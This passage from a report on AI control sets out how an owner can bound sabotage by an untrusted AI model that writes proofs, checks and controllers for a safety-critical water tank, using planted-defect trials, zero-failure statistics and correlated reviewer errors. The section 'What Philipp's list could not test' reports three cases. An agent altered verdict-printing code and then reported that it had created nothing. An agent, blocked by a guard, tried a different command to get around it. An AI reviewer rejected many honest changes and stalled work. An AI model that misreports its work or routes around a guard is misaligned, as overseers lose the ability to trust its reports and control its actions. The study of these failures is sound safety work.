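The largest group of survivors points to a case that Philipp described but did not build. The theorem about the clause checker covers only soundness. A fuller specification would add completeness:

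$$\mathrm{valid}(F,P) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{check}(F,P)=\text{accept}.$$

$\mathrm{valid}(F,P)$ means that every step of certificate $P$ follows the rules of the format and the last step refutes the formula $F$. Lean Kernel Arena tests its own equipment with *always-reject*, a program that is sound only because it rejects everything. On an early version of the arena's tests, it scored 42 out of 42 for soundness and 0 out of 94 for completeness.

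A checker that never accepts a proof satisfies the soundness theorem, but anyone would notice it. A checker that rejects valid proofs only in certain cases also satisfies the theorem and is harder to notice. If its author is honest, the owner has to do some rewriting after a wrong rejection, but an untrusted author could choose which valid proofs to reject. If the checker rejected every valid proof for the tank above the town, engineers might spend weeks looking for a mistake that isn't there, and then somebody might decide to open the tank without a proof. The owner would then be relying on an unproved controller, even though the checker had accepted nothing false.

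In Philipp's system, only 14 worked examples and the benchmarks establish what the clause checker should accept. The fast version accepted all 206 proofs in one benchmark, some of them several gigabytes long, so it is not too strict in general. But a checker that rejected only one owner's proofs would have got the same score. A second sound checker helps because it would accept the proofs that the first one wrongly rejected.

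A completeness theorem would close the gap more firmly. Lennon-Bertrand (2025), in *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?*, splits the correctness of a checking program into three parts: a "yes" is always right, a "no" is always right, and the program always answers. Completeness follows from these. If a certificate is valid, the program must answer, and it can't answer "no" because that would be wrong, so it answers "yes". (The question has to be whether the certificate is valid. A bad certificate can accompany a formula that really has no solution, and the checker should still reject it.)

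The difficulty of proving such a theorem depends on the checker. Fichte and Szeider report that, for the kind of certificate their program handles, one of its three checks accepts whenever the property it tests is true. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) contains soundness and completeness theorems in Lean for a program that checks whether text fits a grammar. A completeness theorem also seems feasible for a certificate whose steps name the earlier lines they use, although people would have to review the definition of "valid" as well.

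Proof assistants are much harder to verify. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (Sozeau, 2021) describes a checker for Coq's core logic that is both correct and complete. But Lennon-Bertrand points out that proving such a checker always returns an answer relies on a property that implies the logic is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem the logic can't prove its own consistency. Correctness and completeness need weaker properties, so developers can still prove them.

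The easier remedy is to include valid proofs in every trial. Ma and colleagues had AI auditors write both correct and faulty programs for each specification, each labelled with the verdict it should get. An owner can do the same with certificates, including some from the most dangerous sites.

### What Philipp's list could not test

A list of planted defects covers only the attacks that somebody thought of. To go further, Philipp told AI agents to attack the system and deceive a check that didn't know about the attack, but their safety guardrails made them refuse or stop. One agent had already altered the code that prints verdicts, yet it wrote in its final report that it had created nothing. Philipp sees this as another reason to inspect the files directly.

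The AI agent that coordinated the project then wrote the list. Nearly all the agents were the same model, so the agent that wrote the attacks may well share blind spots with the agents that wrote the defences.

The clean rerun is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the agents wrote the repairs for the same defects that are on the list. Philipp acknowledges that the rerun doesn't show that the repairs would stop a new variant. After the first repair to the verdict-printing code, an outside reviewer supplied two new variants (both among the 14 in the table), and both got through. The second repair is broader and stops both, but Philipp doesn't report testing it against any newer variants.

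The list doesn't measure every weakness. The guards run under the same computer account as the agents they are supposed to restrain, and Philipp leaves separating them to future work. During the trial, a guard stopped the coordinating agent from deleting some leftover files. The agent then tried another command, which the guard didn't cover, and a separate permission system stopped it. The agent was only trying to tidy up, so an owner can't assume that only a malicious model will try to get around a guard.

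### How to run a stronger trial

**Outside authors** should write the defects, ideally people and models that had no part in building the checks. Anyone can submit tests to the Lean Kernel Arena, and invalid proofs are especially welcome. The Arena's collection of invalid proofs has more than doubled since its early version. The owner of a private pipeline could pay a security firm for each planted defect that gets past the checks.

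**Unseen examples** help show whether a repair works generally or only on the defects used to develop it. The owner can divide the defects at random into two halves, use one to find and repair gaps, and keep the other sealed until the repairs are finished. Variants of the same defect should stay in the same half, or the sealed half will contain near copies of defects the repairers have already seen. Each sealed example gives a fair test only once. If the owner changes the checks because of it, it joins the permanent tests and somebody has to write a replacement.

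A test with planted defects also needs changes without them, because a reviewer that rejects everything catches every defect. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (Zhou, 2026) reports such a test for AI agents that write tools to analyse X-ray data, using 65 planted defects and 69 changes without one. Automatic checks let through all 69 changes without planted defects and 47 of the defects. An AI reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, then caught 46 of those 47 defects, but it also rejected 40 of the 69 changes without planted defects (58%).

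Zhou tried eight models as reviewer. The weakest at finding defects caught 31 of the 47, and the number of honest changes wrongly rejected ranged from none to 40. The three GPT models caught the most defects and also raised the most false alarms. Most of their objections to honest changes were about real weaknesses, usually incomplete tests, so the 58% partly reflects how strictly the reviewer judged imperfect work. Such strictness can still hold up work. One coding model made ten attempts to write the same tool, and three of them used up all five permitted submissions with an objection from the reviewer still unresolved.

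Zhou's design has other features worth copying. Four of the wrong calculations appeared twice, once with a test that exposed the error and once with a test that missed it. The automatic checks stopped all four when the test exposed the error, but none of the 15 wrong results whose tests missed it, so their success depended entirely on the tests supplied with the code. A second model read the reviewer's reasons and found that 44 of the reviewer's 46 correct rejections named the planted defect. The other two may have been luck. The only defect that got past everything was a test that checks nothing, the same class that did best against Philipp's system. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected that defect when it saw the unchanged code again, which is a reason to submit each example several times.

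**A fixed audit budget** makes the trial resemble ordinary work. Reviewers who know that a trial is under way can read everything twice, but they won't do that for 1,000 tanks. Suppose the owner submits 30 planted defects among 270 honest pieces of work, and people have time to read 40 of the 300. A trusted model flags 24 of the defects and 27 honest pieces, 51 in all. If people pick 40 of the 51 at random and recognise every defect they read, they will find on average

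$$24 \times \frac{40}{51} \approx 19$$

of the 30. The trusted model's catch rate is 80%, but the arrangement as a whole catches only about 63%. The owner should set the budget before the trial, base it on what the company will really pay for, and not tell the reviewers which weeks contain planted work.

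## Turning test results into a bound on sabotage

If reviewers in a trial find 19 of 30 planted defects, the owner can roughly estimate the miss rate as 11 in 30. A trial in which they find every defect is harder to interpret. The observed miss rate is zero, but a trial with only five or ten defects is too small to show that the checks never fail.

### The limit after no failures

Suppose each planted defect gets past the checks with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. The checks then stop all $n$ of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. A clean result would be surprising if $p$ were large, so the owner can rule out every value of $p$ that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is the 95% upper limit:

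$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a bad reaction. For larger trials, $3/n$ is close enough because $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends $3/n$ to surgeons who have seen more than 30 patients without a complication.

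| Defects planted, none got through | Exact limit | $3/n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 39 | 7.4% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Philipp's checks stopped all 5 false certificates and all 39 mismatched queries in his trial. The trial of 300 is one an owner might commission.

A limit of 45% means that if the miss rate were higher than that, five clean results in a row would happen less than one time in 20. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the miss rate is below 45%. To say that, the owner would also need a prior belief about the miss rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses this approach.

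If one of the 300 defects gets through, the limit rises to 1.6%. After repairing the gap, the owner needs a new trial to bring the limit back to 1%, because the other 299 results came from the old version of the checks.

A trial needs about 3,000 defects to support a limit of 0.1% and about 30,000 to support a limit of 0.01%. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, think testing can give strong evidence for failure rates down to about 0.01%. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing can't establish the reliability required of software that lives depend on.

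### Why a hand-made list doesn't fit the formula

Littlewood and Rushby count testing as statistically valid only if the test cases occur with the same probabilities as in real use and the results are judged correctly. An engineer who tests a tank controller against ordinary weather could approximate those probabilities by replaying past inflows. But nobody has a record of how often saboteurs attempt each kind of flaw, and a saboteur can choose its flaw after studying the checks.

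The planted defects aren't independent either. Of the 39 mismatched queries, 36 came from one test suite. Suppose all 39 were variations on six ideas, and the checks stop either every variation on an idea or none. Then the trial tested only six things, and the limit rises from 7.4% to 39%.

Even a properly measured 1% would only be an average, and a saboteur who knew the weak spots could do much better.

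The figures in the table limit what the owner can claim from the tests. Even if Philipp's five certificates had been a random sample, the tests alone could not have ruled out a miss rate of 45%. They weren't, so the uncertainty is larger, and no formula gives its size.

### What a soundness theorem does differently

Philipp doesn't have to rely on those five tests, because his checker also has a soundness theorem. If the trusted base is correct, the checker's miss rate is zero.

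If the trusted base has a fault, however, the theorem provides no limit, because an author who finds the fault may be able to exploit it every time. The owner's doubt about the theorem therefore applies to all the proofs at once. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 1% chance that the trusted base has a fault the author can exploit. Across 1,000 tanks, there is then a 99% chance that no false proof will pass and a 1% chance that any number could.

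Littlewood and Rushby call a component "perfect" if it never fails in use. They note that a proof of correctness is only evidence of perfection, because the specification may be wrong, so somebody still has to judge how likely the component is to be imperfect. UK assessors, they report, commonly refuse to credit any system with a failure probability below about one in 10,000 or 100,000, however good the evidence is. After the kernel bugs of 2026, an owner should probably be at least that cautious about a proof assistant that checks an untrusted author's proofs.

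### Two reviewers who miss the same things

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of altered statements, and the owner rejects a statement if either objects. If their misses are independent, they jointly miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If they miss exactly the same statements, the second reviewer adds nothing and they jointly miss 10%. With miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$ and a correlation $\rho$ between their misses, the joint rate is

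$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)},$$

which for these two reviewers is $0.01 + 0.09\rho$. In one of its tests, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* found average correlations of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between families. At those values our two reviewers would jointly miss 4.2% and 3.3%. Choosing a reviewer from another family helps a little, but the result is still more than three times the independent figure.

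Engineers learned long ago to distrust failure estimates that assume independence. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority, in the hope that the versions will rarely fail together. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Students at two American universities wrote the versions from one specification, which they were told not to discuss. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

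Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 tests.

About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program, and programs from different universities shared faults. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Others considered only one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They didn't blame the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment.

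They cautioned that they had studied only one small problem. Their result shows that nobody should calculate the benefit of extra versions by multiplying failure rates, but not that extra versions are useless. Littlewood and Rushby agree, and add that the average benefit can be considerable, though it is hard to determine for a particular system.

### Shared errors among AI models

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They had 23 models, run in five agent systems, each write the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of the 48 failed together on 429 of the million further tests, compared with about 115 expected. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them. This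 mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents.

Majority votes among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million tests. Part of the gain came from outvoting one especially unreliable program, which accounted for over half of the failures. Voting couldn't remove the mistakes that programs shared, and the worst trios failed on 419 tests. The lower average is a good result if the inputs arrive at random, but not if an adversary can choose them.

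AI judges share errors too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, for example by whether one sentence follows from the other. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independence would predict fewer than one. With $k$ judges and an average correlation $\bar\phi$ between their errors, the panel is worth about

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

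independent votes. At that correlation, no number of extra judges would bring it above 2.6. When the nine were unanimous they were right 90.9% of the time, not the 99.99% that independent votes would give. (The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the errors may have been reasonable readings.)

Better models may make this worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

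With three or more reviewers, even knowing the correlation between every pair isn't enough. Suppose reviewers A, B and C look at four flaws, in one of two situations:

| Flaw | Situation 1: who misses it | Situation 2: who misses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | nobody |
| 2 | A | B and C |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | A and B |

In both situations each reviewer misses two flaws and each pair has one miss in common, so the correlations are identical, but a flaw gets past every reviewer only in situation 1. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the reviewers fail together, and measures the effect on 67 language models. All of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), about twice the 2.3% that a standard statistical model predicts from the pairwise correlations. With only 17 such problems,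 the 95% interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. On programming tasks, all the models failed together 7.9% of the time.

The simplest remedy is to test the reviewers as a group. If the owner plants 300 altered statements and none gets past every reviewer, the formula for no failures applies to the whole panel without anyone having to estimate a correlation. The result still holds only for flaws like the planted ones.

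*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* also describes a test for cases where nobody knows the right answer. The owner separately asks both reviewers about a claim and its opposite, such as "this tank can overflow" and "this tank cannot overflow". If both reviewers accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. Passing the test doesn't show that the reviewers share no errors, because both could accept the false claim and reject the true one without contradicting themselves.

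### Combining a test with a proof

Checks of different kinds are a better combination. Littlewood and Rushby's work began with the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of software, which must be assumed to fail occasionally. The other is so simple that it might have no design faults at all. If the complex system fails in a fraction $p_A$ of emergencies and the simple one has a fault with probability $p_B$, then

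$$\Pr[\text{both fail}] \le p_A\,p_B.$$

They assume the worst case, in which a faulty simple system fails whenever the complex one does. They can still multiply the two probabilities, because whether the simple system has a fault is a fixed fact about its design and gives no information about whether the complex one will fail in this emergency. They then add a term $C$ for causes of failure common to both systems, such as a misunderstood requirement, which gives $C + p_A p_B$.

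Suppose a trusted model misses 10% of false claims, and the owner has a 1% doubt about the theorem backing a claim. Against a saboteur who has found a fault in the trusted base, the owner should count only the 1%, plus $C$, rather than multiply the two figures to get 0.1% plus $C$. Multiplying is more reasonable for emergencies, which don't look for weaknesses, but a saboteur may pair the fault with a false claim that the trusted model is likely to miss. $C$ may well exceed 1% if both checks rely on the same specification.

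### Repeated attempts

So far each figure has been for a single attempt. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of passing and the author makes 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

If the first detection ends the author's work, the chance is 1%, because the author gets no second attempt if the first is detected. The chance rises to 3% if work ends after the third detection, and to 9.6% if it ends after the tenth. The owner's response to a detection can therefore matter as much as the miss rate.

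The rule has to apply to every copy of the model, and the owner should recheck whatever the model has already delivered. The rule should also count only confirmed flaws, since most of a weak reviewer's alarms may be false. Even then, the owner will sometimes dismiss an honest model for an accidental mistake. That may be too strict for 999 of the tanks, but it seems acceptable for the tank above the town.

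How well the rule works also depends on what the author knows:

| Where the 1% comes from | 100 attempts allowed | First detection ends the work |
|---|---|---|
| Each attempt independently has a 1% chance | 63% | 1% |
| One of 100 kinds of flaw always passes, and the author tries each kind once without knowing which | 100% | 1% |
| One of 100 kinds of flaw always passes, and the author knows which | 100% | 100% |

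The last row is the reason to keep the details of the checks from the author where possible, and not to let it practise against them.

### A bound for the tank, stage by stage

Suppose an untrusted model submits a complete package for the tank above the town, including the controller, the proof, the statement and the world model. For each stage, the owner records an upper limit on the chance that a flaw placed there gets through, along with the source of that figure. The numbers in this example are invented.

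| Stage | Limit | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of the proof | 0% | Proved | The soundness theorem of a verified kernel, if the trusted base is correct |
| Trusted base | 1% | Assumed | The owner's judgement, with several up-to-date kernels |
| Tools that move files and report verdicts | 1% | Measured | 300 planted defects, none accepted |
| Statement | 10% | Measured | 29 altered statements, none of which got past both reviewers |
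| World model | 20% | Assumed | The author supplied the inflow limit, and nobody has measured the flow in a storm |

If the author puts a flaw in one stage, its chance of success is at most the largest figure, 20%. If it puts a flaw in every stage, the chance is at most the sum:

$$0 + 1 + 1 + 10 + 20 = 32\%.$$

Adding the stages' chances of failure is safe even if the stages tend to fail together, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Multiplying them would be a mistake because the stages don't back each other up the way two reviewers of one statement do. For example, even a perfect kernel can't catch a false inflow figure.

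The weakest stage contributes most of the total. Planting 3,000 defects in the tools instead of 300 would lower the total from 32% to about 31%. Halving the doubt about the world model would lower it to 22%, and might require only a flow meter and a month of measurements in wet weather.

Each of the two measured limits holds with 95% confidence, so the owner can be only 90% confident that both hold. Using 97.5% for each restores 95% confidence in both. This raises the limits to 1.2% and 12%, and the total to about 34%.

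A much bigger problem is that both measured figures apply to sabotage only if we also assume that the author's flaws are no harder to catch than the planted ones. An owner who won't assume this has to enter 100% for both stages, which makes the bound useless. The 32% is also the chance that sabotage succeeds if the author attempts it. If the owner thinks there is a 1% chance of an attempt, the overall figure is 0.32%, but nothing in the trial supports the 1%.

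For this tank, the owner can avoid most of these assumptions by writing the statement by hand and having an engineer build the world model from measurements at the site. The untrusted model can then no longer place a flaw in either. People can still make honest mistakes in both, and the owner should estimate those separately. The limit on sabotage falls from 32% to 2%, with 1% from the trusted base and 1% from the tools. The tools' 1% still depends on how good the planted defects were, which is another reason to have people read the tools' code.
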